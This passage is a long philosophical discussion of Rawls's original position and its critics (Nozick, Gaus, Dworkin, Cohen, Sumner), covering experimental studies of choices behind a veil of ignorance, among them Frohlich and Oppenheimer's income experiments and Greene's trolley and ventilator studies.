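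His main argument appeals to reciprocity and builds on the argument from equal division. As a society lets productive people earn more, everyone gains at first. Once the worst off reach the highest position they can, the better off can gain more only at the expense of the worst off. Society must stop there under the difference principle but may go further under restricted utility.

Rawls thought that restricted utility is more demanding for the worse off than the difference principle is for the better off. In the example, this is false if we count the units each person gives up, since C gives up one under restricted utility and A gives up three under the difference principle. It is more plausible if we consider what each has left.

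Rawls wrote that it was hard to imagine a suitable condition of reciprocity other than the difference principle. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) describes a well-motivated account of reciprocity that supports restricted utility, then defends another that supports the difference principle. If he is right, a party who wants reciprocity still has to decide which kind she wants.

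Rawls's parties do not choose on grounds of fairness, so they also need a reason of their own to care about reciprocity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* finds such reasons in their concern for self-respect and stability. Under restricted utility, the lowest wages may fall when more people look for work, and society need not respond as long as it maintains the minimum. Rawls feared that a discouraged underclass would develop, dependent on welfare and taking no part in politics. Better-off citizens would keep trying to reduce the minimum, and there would be no agreed standard for settling the dispute.

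The encyclopedia points to the low political participation of the poorest citizens in existing welfare states. This is weak evidence against restricted utility, because those states also fall short of two things restricted utility guarantees: fair equality of opportunity and political liberties of roughly equal worth. We can't tell from these states whether poor people would still withdraw if only the difference principle were missing.

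A defender of restricted utility can also set the minimum high enough to address Rawls's worry. Jeremy Waldron proposed setting it at the lowest level that meets basic needs and keeps the strains of commitment from becoming excessive. If living on 4 units would make people in C too resentful to support their institutions, the minimum has to be higher than 4. Rawls could reply that they would resent being made worse off for A's benefit however much they had, but this is less certain if they already have equal liberties and enough to live on.

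Gustafsson argues in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that adopting the difference principle is sometimes clearly not in any party's individual interest.

### Nozick's objections

Besides objecting to the length of Rawls's list, libertarians argue that rights limit the options before any social choice begins, as Nozick did in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On this view, if I have a right to decide which city I live in, a society should not rank arrangements that make that choice for me.

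Suppose A has this kind of right to whatever she earns in the market. Both schedules with a minimum violate it if they tax her without her consent, and forced labour violates C's right to control her own body. Only the market without a minimum is left, so the parties have nothing to decide. A theorist who takes this view has to justify the rights without relying on the agreement, perhaps by appeal to the status of persons. C can fairly ask why A should have such a right to her earnings before anyone has agreed to a system of property. Rawls thought that people's entitlements depend on the public rules of a just society, so they cannot limit the choice of those rules.

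Nozick's other objection is that the original position can lead only to end-state principles, which judge a distribution by how much each person has. He favoured historical principles, which judge it by how people came to have what they have. He imagined students who have taken an exam and must divide the total points among themselves without knowing their grades. They would probably divide the points equally, since none of them knows who did well. Nozick thought this showed only that they lacked the information needed to give each student the grade he or she had earned. Rawls's parties lack the same kind of information, because the veil hides everything that people have done.

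Rawls replied that the difference principle does not require any observable pattern of shares. It regulates a fair process, and shares can be just only if people have actually gone through that process. In two societies, members of groups A, B and C might hold 7, 6 and 5 units respectively. If people in the first society earned these amounts under fair rules, and corrupt officials in the second happened to hand out the same amounts, only the first distribution would be just.

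This answers the charge that history makes no difference in Rawls's theory. But his parties still choose the rules by comparing the shares people can expect under them, and history counts only once the rules are in place. They might choose a libertarian society because it offered the best prospects, but never because people were already entitled to their property. So adding libertarian principles to the list does not meet Nozick's objection. Rawls said if the parties rejected those principles, libertarians would have to criticise the original position itself, which is what Nozick did.

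### Packages and single rights

The parties might consider a whole schedule of rights at once or each right separately. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, farmers and herders who have no rules consider two rights.

| Right | Farmers | Herders |
|---|---|---|
| To compensation for crops that animals eat | +5 | −2 |
| To use wells on farmland | −2 | +5 |
| Both rights together | +3 | +3 |

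If the parties vote on each right separately, the herders veto the first and the farmers veto the second, so neither passes. Everyone accepts the two rights when they are voted on as a package.

Russell Hardin noticed that Hobbes's choice between government and anarchy is a very large package. Andrew Lister calls the move to smaller questions "zooming in," and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the contract tends to shrink as the parties zoom in.

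Large packages have the opposite problem, because the parties may accept a term that benefits none of them. Suppose someone adds a duty to pay for the ruler's palace, which costs each group 2 and benefits neither. The package is still worth 1 to each group, so both would accept it if they could only accept or reject the whole package.

It is not obvious whether the parties should consider rights one at a time or as a package. When a herder asks why he must pay for damaged crops, the farmers can answer that they would not let him use the wells otherwise. This is a good answer because the two rights depend on each other. Nobody can defend the palace this way, because both groups would be better off without it. A theorist could therefore accept packages but reject any that would be better for everyone with a part removed.

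Many packages still pass that test. It does not rank the market with a minimum against the market without one, because C prefers the first and A the second. Narveson's two-stage bargain takes the minimum out of the package, which lets A veto it.

Another solution is to vote on each right separately but allow payments. The farmers could give the herders 3 units to accept the duty to compensate farmers, for a net gain of 2 to the farmers and 1 to the herders. This works when people can transfer benefits, but it works badly for freedom of worship, because a minority might not accept any payment the majority could offer.

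### The order of choices

The herders might accept the duty to pay for crops because the farmers have promised to vote for the wells next. But once the first right is in force, the farmers have 5, and they would fall to 3 if they kept their promise. The herders should therefore refuse to vote first unless something binds the farmers to that promise.

The order of agreements can matter even when everyone keeps their promises. In Rawls's theory, choosing principles is the first of four stages. People then design a constitution, make laws, and apply the laws to particular cases. The veil of ignorance becomes thinner at each stage, so lawmakers know facts about their society that the original parties did not. In Buchanan's theory, people first agree to set up a "protective state" to keep the peace, and then a "productive state" to provide goods that benefit everyone but that individuals would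 not pay for alone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Thrasher objects that choosing in stages can produce results that the parties could not justify to themselves, because the results depend on the path they took. This can happen in the running example if the parties know nothing about the groups' sizes at the first stage and use maximin, then learn at the second stage that the groups are equally large and use the average.

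| First comparison, by worst position | Second comparison, by average | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The highest minimum (5) beats the market with a minimum (4) | The market without a minimum (6.67) beats the highest minimum (6.00) | Market without a minimum |
| The market with a minimum (4) beats the market without one (3) | The market with a minimum (7.00) beats the highest minimum (6.00) | Market with a minimum |

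In the first row, the parties end up with the market without a minimum. The market with a minimum is better by both standards they used, the worst position and the average, but they cannot choose it because they eliminated it at the first stage.

Rawls can reply that his later stages are different, because his lawmakers use their additional information to find out what the principles already chosen by the parties require. This reply works as long as the later stages do not introduce a new standard. Stark's proposal for disabled people is more open to the objection, because her constitutional delegates suppose that they may be unable to work, an assumption the original parties do not make.

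The parties could remove the problem by making every decision at once. But they would then have to choose detailed laws while knowing almost nothing about their society, or choose basic principles while knowing facts that might bias them.

### Parties who keep their different values

Rawls thought every social contract theory had to standardise people's interests in some way to give them a shared point of view. If a theorist follows Gaus and leaves people's disagreements in place, the parties reach a set of acceptable schedules instead of a single one.

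Even in the original example, A, B and C all prefer each of the three markets to no agreement, but they disagree about which is best. A prefers the market without a minimum, B the one with the lower minimum, and C the one with the higher minimum. Changing from any of these to another would make someone worse off, so they can't unanimously choose one of the three.

The groups disagree here because they get different shares, but Gaus is more concerned with disagreements about values. Some members of C might belong to a church that teaches people to rely on their own congregation for help, and so might prefer the market without a minimum even though it leaves them poorer. A member of A who values equality might prefer the highest minimum. If we replaced these people with parties who care only about primary goods, the parties would agree on a single answer, but the people themselves might see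 no reason to accept it.

Hédoin describes this as a trade-off between getting a definite answer and getting one that real people are likely to put into practice.

A set of acceptable schedules can still support some rights. All three markets give C a right against force and rights to own and trade, so she can claim these whichever market her society adopts. She can't claim a minimum on the same basis, because one acceptable schedule doesn't include it.

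Ryan Muldoon sees an advantage in the diversity that Rawls removes, arguing that people with different perspectives are more likely to discover good arrangements. A shared point of view is useful only if it includes all the relevant information, and we have no reason to expect any single one to do so. For example, someone who judges a proposal by its effect on incomes may not notice that it moves the weekly market to one group's holy day. Muldoon's argument is a strong reason to consult many kinds of people when drawing up the options, but a weaker reason to expect them to agree on one.

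Moehler gives the contract two levels. At the first, people look for rules that all can endorse from their own moral views. Where they disagree too deeply for this, they move to the second level, where they reason only about how to advance their own interests and look for rules of cooperation that benefit everyone. For example, two religious communities that cannot agree on why they should tolerate each other might still agree not to attack each other, because both would lose from fighting.

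The second level gives people a way to live together when moral argument fails, but it brings back the problems of bargaining. Moehler uses a modified version of Nash's bargaining solution at this level, so what people get depends partly on how well they would do without an agreement. A powerful group may also have reason to claim that a moral disagreement can't be resolved, if it expects to do better at the second level.

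### Choosing within the set

Aggregation, bargaining and social evolution are the main methods that theorists have proposed for choosing one schedule from the acceptable set.

Different ways of combining people's rankings can give different results. Suppose A makes up 40 per cent of the population, B 25 per cent and C 35 per cent. If everyone votes for her favourite, the market without a minimum wins with 40 per cent. If people vote on two schedules at a time, the market with a minimum beats the market without one by 60 to 40 and the highest minimum by 65 to 35. The parties would have to agree on a voting method first, and A has a reason to prefer the first method because her favourite wins under it.

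Comparing how much people gain and lose would provide more information, but we can often do so only roughly. Suppose we know that a unit is worth the same to A as to B, but not how much it is worth to C. The market with a minimum still has a higher total than the market without one, because A's loss and B's gain cancel out and C gains. The highest minimum has the highest total only if a unit is worth more than four times as much to C as to the others. If we don't know whether it is, we can eliminate the market without a minimum but can't choose between the other two schedules. Sen pointed out that incomplete comparisons may narrow the options in this way without identifying a best one. Brian Kogelmann argues that aggregation can produce a single answer given reasonable assumptions about people's preferences, but someone who rejects those assumptions can still reject the answer.

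Bargaining avoids comparisons between people, but theorists still have to defend a particular rule and a particular no-agreement point. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein showed that two people who take turns making offers will, in certain cases, reach the division that Nash's rule selects. This makes the rule look less arbitrary, but a result about how people would bargain does not show that the outcome is fair.

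Gaus relies on social evolution. People try out different rules, copy one another and gradually settle on one that most of them follow. Each person then has a reason to follow it, even if she would have preferred another, because doing so lets her cooperate with her neighbours.

Brian Skyrms's work on the stag hunt shows how this might happen. Suppose that hunting stag together is worth 3 to each hunter, hunting hare is worth 2 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting stag alone is worth 1. If people meet at random and copy whoever does best, everyone will end up hunting stag if more than half do so at the start, and hare if fewer than half do. Either result is stable, because a few people who try the alternative will do worse than everyone else.

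In the model, a population can reach a single answer without anyone choosing it. But the hare hunters are stuck with an arrangement that is worse for all of them, and only because of where they started. So a rule's survival is a poor reason to endorse it. If C is told that she has no minimum because her ancestors happened to settle on a market without one, she could reasonably ask for a better explanation.

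Gaus can answer that evolution selects only among schedules that everyone prefers to no agreement, so its accidents cannot do too much harm. In the original example, this limit protects C from forced labour, because she would be better off with no agreement. It does not protect her if A can threaten her with something worse. When the no-agreement benefits were 9, 1 and −2, everyone gained from forced labour, so a society could settle on it. Gaus's parties have moral values, so some of them would presumably refuse forced labour even then. Parties who care only about their own benefit would have no such reason to reject it.

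## What real people choose when they do not know their place

Rawls and Harsanyi worked out what their parties would choose by thinking about it. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer doubted that one person could do this reliably, because nobody understands other people's values well enough to predict what a group will agree on after discussion. So they put the question to groups of students.

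In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987), Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey tested two predictions they found in Rawls: that people in something like the original position would agree unanimously, and that they would agree on the difference principle. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports 98 experiments at the University of Manitoba, the University of Maryland, Florida State University and Warsaw University.

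### Four principles for five students

Each group of five students read about four ways to judge a distribution of income:

- maximise the lowest income, which stood for Rawls's difference principle
- maximise the average income, which stood for Harsanyi's view
- maximise the average after guaranteeing everyone a minimum, which the group had to specify
- maximise the average while keeping the gap between the richest and the poorest within a limit, which the group also had to specify

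The students practised on the four distributions below, which give yearly household incomes in dollars. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), which repeats the experiment with AI agents in place of people, gives the proportion of the population in each of the five classes. The averages in the table follow from those proportions.

| Class | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
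|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (5%) | 32,000 | 28,000 | 31,000 | 21,000 |
| Medium high (10%) | 27,000 | 22,000 | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Medium (50%) | 24,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 | 19,000 |
| Medium low (25%) | 13,000 | 17,000 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Low (10%) | 12,000 | 13,000 | 14,000 | 15,000 |
| Average | 20,750 | 19,150 | 19,850 | 18,050 |

Maximising the average selects distribution 1, and maximising the lowest income selects distribution 4. A guaranteed minimum of $14,000 selects distribution 3, and a limit of $15,000 on the gap selects distribution 2.

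After passing a test on the principles, each student made four choices alone. Each time, she picked a principle, drew a slip that assigned her to an income class, and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The slip also showed what she would have received under the other principles. On one slip, a person in the lowest class received 60 cents if she had chosen to maximise the average income and $1.30 if she had chosen to maximise the lowest income.

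The group then chose one principle together. The students knew who they were and what they believed, but not which class they would be in. They did not know which distributions the experimenters would use, only that these might look different from the earlier ones and that more money was at stake. They could propose principles of their own, and they talked for about 25 minutes on average before voting by secret ballot. If they all agreed, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted their principle and assigned each student to a class at random. If they did not, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. The no-agreement point was therefore mild, and nobody could improve her position by holding out.

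In some later sessions, the students had to earn their incomes by correcting spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. The experimenters did not describe this task until the group had chosen, so a student could not tell whether her talents would help her.

### What the groups chose

Eighty-one groups chose a principle, and about 78 per cent of them chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum. Ten groups chose to maximise the average with no minimum, and only one chose to maximise the lowest income. Nearly all the rest chose to limit the gap between rich and poor.

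Rawls was right that people could agree. Of the 83 groups that needed unanimity, 76 reached it, including every group in North America, where students could talk for as long as they liked. The seven failures were all in Warsaw, where the experimenters called a vote after five minutes and ended the session at the first deadlock. Twelve other Warsaw groups agreed under the same rule. So agreement depends partly on how long people may keep trying, which theorists can easily overlook when they only imagine the discussion.

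The recorded discussions suggest why the guaranteed minimum was so popular. Students worried that people at the bottom would go hungry or have no way out of poverty, but they also wanted to reward work and keep their own chance of a high income. One who hoped to be rich said, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry." Rawls's parties could not say this, because they take no interest in how the others do. The students were partly protecting themselves in case they ended up poor and partly saying what they thought people deserve.

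Frohlich and Oppenheimer also tried to push people towards maximising the lowest income. In some sessions they made the practice distributions more unequal, so that the worst outcomes were harsher. In others they credited each student with $40 and had the group choose a principle for distributing losses from it, because people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains. In another set of sessions they removed every mention of justice, in case students were trying to please them by sounding fair. A guaranteed minimum remained the usual choice. These checks suggest that the result did not depend on the wording, although all the sums were small.

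### How the result bears on Rawls and Harsanyi

Most groups chose something close to restricted utility, the conception Rawls found hardest to argue against. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had expected this. They cite a 1981 model by Roger Howe and John Roemer in which moderately cautious people choose a guaranteed minimum with no limit on income above it. They also quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who thought Rawls's arguments for maximin were really arguments for insuring against disaster. A homeowner insures her house against fire, but she doesn't spend everything she has to make the worst outcome as good as possible.

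The result counts against the claim that ordinary people who do not know their place will naturally choose the difference principle. It is weaker evidence against Rawls's own argument for the principle, which did not rest mainly on maximin and also appealed to reciprocity and stability, considerations that may never have occurred to a student. In his 1995 introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism*, Rawls also accepted that a reasonable liberal conception of justice could replace the difference principle with one that improves general well-being while guaranteeing a minimum level of means.

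The results support Harsanyi more than they appear to, because the students could maximise only average income, whereas his parties maximise average utility. Moving from distribution 1 to distribution 3 gives the two lower classes $950 per head of the whole population and costs the three higher classes $1,850. Average utility therefore rises if a dollar is worth about twice as much to people in the lower classes as to the others, which is quite plausible. Moving from distribution 3 to distribution 4 gives the lowest class another $100 per head of the population and costs the three higher classes $1,900, so a dollar would have to be worth 19 times as much to the poorest for average utility to rise. Someone who maximised average utility could easily prefer distribution 3 to distributions 1 and 4, as a group with a guaranteed minimum of $14,000 would.

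The menu also makes the principles look more different than they are. A group that guaranteed $15,000 would have to choose distribution 4, as would a group that maximised the lowest income. So we can infer little about how egalitarian people are from the popularity of a guaranteed minimum until we know how high they set it.

### The size of the minimum

The minimum that groups chose ranged from $2,000 to $24,000. The average was between $10,000 and $11,500 at each North American university and nearly $20,000 in Warsaw.

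Frohlich and Oppenheimer checked whether the students' backgrounds explained their choices, which would suggest that the veil had failed to make them impartial. Polish and North American students differed in age, ambitions, attitudes to luck and much else, but these differences did not predict which principle a group chose. Groups whose members already favoured redistribution did, however, set higher minimums. This attitude alone accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the minimums, and attitude and country together accounted for 57 per cent.

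Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that the principle came from impartial reasoning, while the size of the minimum was a compromise between people with different values. But the size is most of what matters to a member of C. A right to a minimum could give her 3 units or 5, and the groups did not agree on anything that specific. The students did not know their place but kept their political views, so they resemble Gaus's parties, who keep their own values, more than Rawls's. As Gaus would predict, they agreed on the general form of a right but not on its content.

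### Caution and concern for others

Someone who chooses an equal division behind a veil may be protecting herself, or she may care about how the other person does. Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch designed an experiment to tell these motives apart and reported it in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (Schildberg-Hörisch 2010). An earlier working paper, Hörisch (2008), gives the details.

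She gave 167 students at the University of Mannheim decisions about dividing 12 units of money between two roles. Only half of whatever they took from the first role reached the second. Leaving everything in the first role produced 12 and 0, while taking 8 units from it produced an equal division of 4 and 4. Each student made two of the following decisions:

- In the open version, she knew that she had the first role and another student had the second.
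- In the veil version, she divided the money before learning which role was hers, and another student got the other role.
- In the risk version, she also chose before learning her role, but nobody had the other role and its money went unpaid.

The person choosing faces exactly the same risk in the veil and risk versions. If she gives more to the second role in the veil version, it must be because her choice also affects somebody else.

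| Version | Average taken from the first role | Chose 12 and 0 behind the veil or under risk | Chose 4 and 4 behind the veil or under risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1.61 | – | – |
| Risk | 3.07 | 32.3% | 4.2% |
| Veil | 3.48 | 27.5% | 13.7% |

Most of the difference between the open and veil versions seems to come from caution, since students took nearly as much from the first role when nobody else was involved. But among the 131 students who faced both the risk and the veil versions, 35 per cent took more when another person was affected and 21 per cent took less. In the working paper, the shift towards equality was clear among the women and absent on average among the men, but only 40 women faced the veil version, so this difference needs to be tested in larger samples. According to the published paper, many participants preferred equality for the other person's sake as well as their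 own.

Harsanyi argued that only someone with an absurd fear of risk would follow maximin. The Mannheim results show that someone who is moderately cautious and also dislikes inequality can make the same choice. Neither Rawls nor Harsanyi can simply add a dislike of inequality to his parties, because both describe parties who consider only their own prospects. A theorist who did add it would get a more equal schedule, but a critic could then object that the equality came from the motive she had added.

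Even with both motives at work, few students chose the equal division. It gave them 4 for certain, a third less than the average of 6 they could expect from an even chance of 12 or 0. Hörisch notes that the share of people who follow maximin varies greatly between experiments. It was 19 and 20 per cent in two studies of choices between societies with different incomes. In a 1979 experiment by Curtis, people divided three dollars between the better and the worse performer in a test of motor skill. Of those who knew which one they were, 13 per cent followed maximin, compared with 52 per cent of those who did not. In a 1993 study by Mitchell and colleagues, which paid nothing for the choices and made participation compulsory, the share was between 65 and 83 per cent, depending on how far income in the imagined society reflected merit. Results this far apart give theorists little reason to treat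 all veils of ignorance as alike when they describe what people choose behind them.

### Choosing who lives

Other experimenters have asked people to reason behind the veil before making a moral judgement. *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments with more than 6,000 people. One used the footbridge case, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a bridge into its path. Participants in the veil group first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would want for themselves. Pushing would give them five chances in six of surviving, and not pushing only one in six. The veil group then judged the ordinary version of the case, as did a control group that had not done the exercise. The veil group was more likely to approve of pushing.

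Huang and colleagues found similar shifts in a medical dilemma, a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and a policy for self-driving cars. In one test with 735 people, a car could save nine pedestrians by swerving and killing its passenger. The veil group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger. The control group did similar arithmetic, but with a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. Afterwards, the control group was less willing to approve of swerving, so the effect comes from giving everyone an equal chance rather than from practice with probabilities.

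Participants in these experiments chose between two options and knew the odds. Telling people that they are equally likely to be anyone builds in Harsanyi's equal-chance assumption. In the footbridge case, maximin gives no reason to prefer either option, since the worst outcome of both is death, and neither offers the decent guaranteed position that Rawls thought made caution sensible. The results therefore do not favour Harsanyi over Rawls, but they do show how a veil can weaken a right against being used to save others.

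The man on the bridge is in much the same position as the woman whose organs could save five patients. Scanlon would deny that the man must accept being pushed just because he would have chosen that policy before knowing who he was. Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, think their findings support consequentialism, the view that the rightness of acts depends on their results. But the findings show only that people approve of pushing more often after this exercise. Someone who believes the man has a right not to be pushed can answer that the exercise led people to overlook that right.

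The evidence that the veil reduces bias is stronger. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked Americans during the pandemic about a hospital with one ventilator left. A 65-year-old had arrived just before a 25-year-old, and whichever of them the doctor saved would live to 80. Older participants tended to oppose giving the ventilator to the younger patient, but those who had first imagined an even chance of being either patient tended to support it. The first study had 414 participants, and a second with 1,276 repeated the result.

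If we measure a life by its length, Rawls's and Harsanyi's rules both favor saving the younger patient. Saving the older patient leads to deaths at 80 and 25, while saving the younger one leads to deaths at 80 and 65, so both the average and the minimum are higher. The study is therefore good evidence that ignorance of one's place can correct for self-interest, but it cannot show which rule people follow when that happens.

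### Liberties and small sums

Rawls cared most about the basic liberties, and these experiments barely test them. The students in *Choosing Justice* compared incomes, so their choices could not show whether they would give up the vote for a higher income. An experimenter can take money from participants but can't take away their religion. She could ask them to choose among imaginary societies with different liberties, but they would not have to live under the one they chose. Researchers have also extended the method beyond income, and *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* applies it to principles for AI.

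The low stakes limit what we can conclude even about income. Rawls's parties choose for a whole lifetime and for their descendants, while a student who drew the lowest class went home with a few dollars less. Frohlich and Oppenheimer made the losses larger without changing the usual choice, but they could not impose an intolerable loss. Rawls thought maximin reasonable only where such losses were possible, so he could expect these students to gamble more than his parties would.

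### Whether real choices can test an imagined agreement

A follower of Rawls can say that the parties are a model, so no experiment can show that the theory predicts their choices wrongly. Rawls specifies what the parties know and what motivates them, then asks what it would be rational for such people to choose. On this view, a student who chooses something else is a different kind of person from the parties. Harsanyi could give the same reply, and he would not have changed his decision rule because students broke it.

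This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that the choices of 78 per cent of groups can refute an argument. But a theorist who relies on it needs another way to check her reasoning about the parties. Often she imagines herself behind the veil and reports what seems sensible, and her judgement may depend on her politics or on how she described the options, as the students' did. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, argue that if the veil removes bias and gives consistent results, a judgement most people reach behind it has some evidence in its favour. The ventilator study supports the first condition, but the variation in how often people follow maximin makes the second doubtful, at least for questions about income.

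Rawls also made factual claims that evidence could refute, however he describes the parties. One was that the worst off would resent having only a guaranteed minimum while others gained at their expense. Most of the students were willing to risk being in that position, which suggests that they did not expect it to be unbearable. They may have been wrong, since none of them had to live on the minimum for years. Better evidence would come from asking people who have spent their lives near the bottom of a society that guarantees a decent minimum whether they still think its terms are fair.

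## Whether the agreement justifies the rights or only restates what was assumed

Even if we knew what every kind of party would choose, C could ask why their choice gives her a right. Each of the four schedules in the running example results from some version of the agreement, so a philosopher who already favours one of them can describe the parties in a way that leads them to choose it.

The objection to the whole method runs as follows:

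1. For each schedule, the parties would choose it under some description of the agreement.
2. So the fact that they would choose a schedule under some description is no reason to accept it. It becomes a reason only if that description is better than the others.
3. The agreement cannot show that its own description is better, because the parties do not exist until the theorist has described them.
4. The reasons for a right are therefore the reasons for the description, and the agreement adds nothing to them.

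Hume made a similar complaint about Locke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume thought that people should keep agreements because doing so is useful to the public. Obeying a government is useful in the same way, so Locke could have appealed to usefulness directly and left out the contract.

The first three steps seem right. The fourth is less certain, because a theorist may need the agreement to find out what her reasons imply.

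### Dworkin on contracts that nobody made

Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973), argues that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". If someone signs a bad deal because she misjudged her interests, her signature is still a reason to hold her to it, but a contract she never signed gives no such reason.

Suppose two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because she is about to win. He tells her that she would have agreed to throw it in if anyone had raised the question before the game. Dworkin thinks this is only another way of saying that throwing in the hand is fair and sensible, and that her imagined agreement gives her no further reason to do it.

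Dworkin also imagines a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday and learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. No court should make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. A member of A can say much the same about the highest minimum. She might have accepted it behind the veil, but she now knows that another schedule would give her more. Dworkin allows that imagined consent sometimes matters, as when a doctor gives blood to an unconscious man who would want it. But that man's consent reflects what he wants in his actual circumstances, while her consent behind the veil reflects what she would want if she knew much less.

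A follower of Rawls can answer that the veil hides only what people should not exploit. Dworkin replies with a dilemma. If principles that let talented people profit from their talents are obviously unfair, the theorist can reject them without asking what the parties would choose. If they are not obviously unfair, she cannot defend the veil by saying that it only excludes unfair principles, because it also changes what is in the parties' interests. This is a strong argument against treating the veil as neutral, but a weaker one against someone who is sure that talents should not affect the choice and does not yet know which principles this rules out.

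Dworkin accepted Rawls's original position as a halfway point in a longer argument, and he tried to work out where that argument began. Each party to a contract has a veto, so he asked what sort of theory would give people one. If a theory starts from a goal, such as average welfare, institutions should simply promote that goal, and vetoes will lead to the same result only by luck or by design. If it starts from a duty, such as obeying God, the theorist should work out the rules from that duty instead of asking what suits each person. A veto makes sense if individuals have interests they are entitled to protect, so at least one right must come before the contract.

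Dworkin concludes that Rawls assumes a right to equal concern and respect in the design of political institutions, because nobody behind the veil of ignorance can get better terms by being different from anyone else. He denies that Rawls assumes a general right to liberty, because the parties may have interests that only restrictions on other people can protect. The right to equal concern and respect is so abstract that one person might argue that it requires equal incomes, another that it requires only careers open to talent, and a third that it requires the highest average welfare with everyone counted alike. The original position is then a device for choosing among these interpretations.

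If Dworkin is right, an agreement can support C's right against forced labour but cannot explain why C counts. Theorists met the same limit when they had to decide whether Sesha or a hen should have a trustee. Dworkin's argument applies less directly to Gauthier, whose bargainers have vetoes because nobody will cooperate at a loss. But Gauthier also needs the proviso to stop A from profiting by force, and Buchanan, who refused to assume any rights, had to allow for slave contracts.

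### Hardin, Cohen and Sumner

Russell Hardin objected that agreement does not make anything right, and that a hypothetical contract lacks even the ordinary uses of a real one. When a farmer sells a cow for $500, an observer learns that she would rather have the money than the cow. An observer learns nothing like this from the agreement in Rawls's original position, because Rawls had to decide what the parties wanted before he could work out what they would choose. Hardin added that people often have a motive to keep a legal contract but none to keep an imaginary one. Gauthier tried to supply such a motive by letting the parties know who they are.

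G. A. Cohen thought that Rawls had looked for fundamental principles in the wrong place. In *Facts and principles*, Cohen (2003) argued that when a fact supports a principle, it does so because of a further principle that does not depend on that fact. For example, suppose people have a right against forced labour because they work badly under compulsion. This fact supports the right only if rules ought to make people better off. If people worked well under compulsion, the right would lose this support, but rules still ought to make people better off. Cohen thought that anyone who keeps asking why a fact matters will eventually reach a principle that depends on no facts.

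Rawls's parties rely on general facts about psychology and economics, so the principles they choose depend on those facts. *Cohen on facts and principles* (2003), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, explains why Cohen found this inconsistent. Rawls designed the choice around the claim that persons are free and equal, and that claim either doesn't depend on the facts or rests on something that doesn't. On this view, as on Dworkin's, the theorist builds the most basic principle into the design before the parties choose anything.

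Another post, Crooked Timber's *Cohen and Rawlsian Constructivism* (2003), doubts that Rawls was Cohen's opponent. Rawls held that the principles of justice are those the parties would select, and one can accept that without believing that every sound principle depends on facts. Cohen's argument also leaves open how to justify the principle at the end of the chain. That principle might even be trivial. "If people work badly under compulsion, they have a right against forced labour" holds whatever the facts are, but only because the fact is now in the "if" clause. Cohen's argument is still a serious problem for anyone who claims that justification starts with the agreement. It is a much smaller problem for C, who needs a right that holds in her own world, not in every possible world.

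L. W. Sumner proposed leaving out the agreement. In *The Moral Foundation of Rights* (1987), he argued that consequences provide a better foundation for rights than natural rights or contracts. Roughly, a person has a moral right if recognising it is the best policy for promoting a suitable goal. People who pursue a goal case by case make mistakes and give in to temptation, so they often achieve more by accepting firm constraints. Harsanyi defended rights in much the same way, but he first imagined a party with an equal chance of being anyone. If the goal is fundamental, Dworkin's argument implies that imagining this party adds nothing to the justification.

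Sumner's account is simpler than Harsanyi's, and C can follow it without imagining anybody. But she would lose her right if recognising it stopped serving the goal, and the gains to A and B would then count as an answer to her complaint. Contract theorists wanted to avoid this, and many of them would accept a more complicated theory to give C a complaint that other people's gains cannot cancel.

### What a model can add

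Most contract theorists use the agreement only to find out what reasons people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia defends this use by comparing the agreement to the rules of inference in a proof. The axioms supply the reasons for a theorem, but the rules of inference still play a part in proving it. Similarly, the original position gathers the relevant reasons and connects them to principles.

The comparison with logical proof is helpful but too generous to the contract argument. Logicians agree that valid rules of inference never lead from true axioms to a false theorem, whereas Dworkin and Scanlon deny that a choice behind a veil of ignorance is a safe way to get from fair conditions to fair principles. Rawls at first hoped for "a kind of moral geometry", but later granted that the argument depends on judgement about how to balance many considerations.

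Even so, people often cannot see what their premises imply. Someone may be sure that a person's identity should not affect the rules, and equally sure that it is unfair for Ann to lose no matter what happens. De Coninck and Van De Putte proved that an original-position argument of the usual kind cannot take account of Ann's complaint, and hardly anyone would have noticed this just by thinking about the veil. Hardin is right that the theorist has to supply the parties' wants, but the theorist can do so without knowing what the parties will choose. Dworkin's poker players do not need a model because the fair answer is obvious, though they might well need one to design a tax system.

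A model's results can also be a reason to reject its premises. A reader who finds the equal-chance assumption attractive may change her mind when she sees that it can lead to forced labour.

### Adjusting the description

Changing the premises in this way is part of Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. A theorist starts with considered judgements, the moral beliefs she holds with some confidence after thinking calmly, and is most reluctant to revise the ones she is surest of. She looks for principles that explain these judgements and also appeal to her in their own right. To show why explanation is not enough, Dworkin gives the example of someone who discovers that our ordinary moral beliefs all help to keep one class in power. This would explain the beliefs, but it would be a reason to distrust them rather than to favour that class.

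Rawls distinguished the viewpoints of the parties, of citizens in a just society, and of "you and me", the real readers. Readers have to decide whether the parties' situation is fair, using everything they believe about justice.

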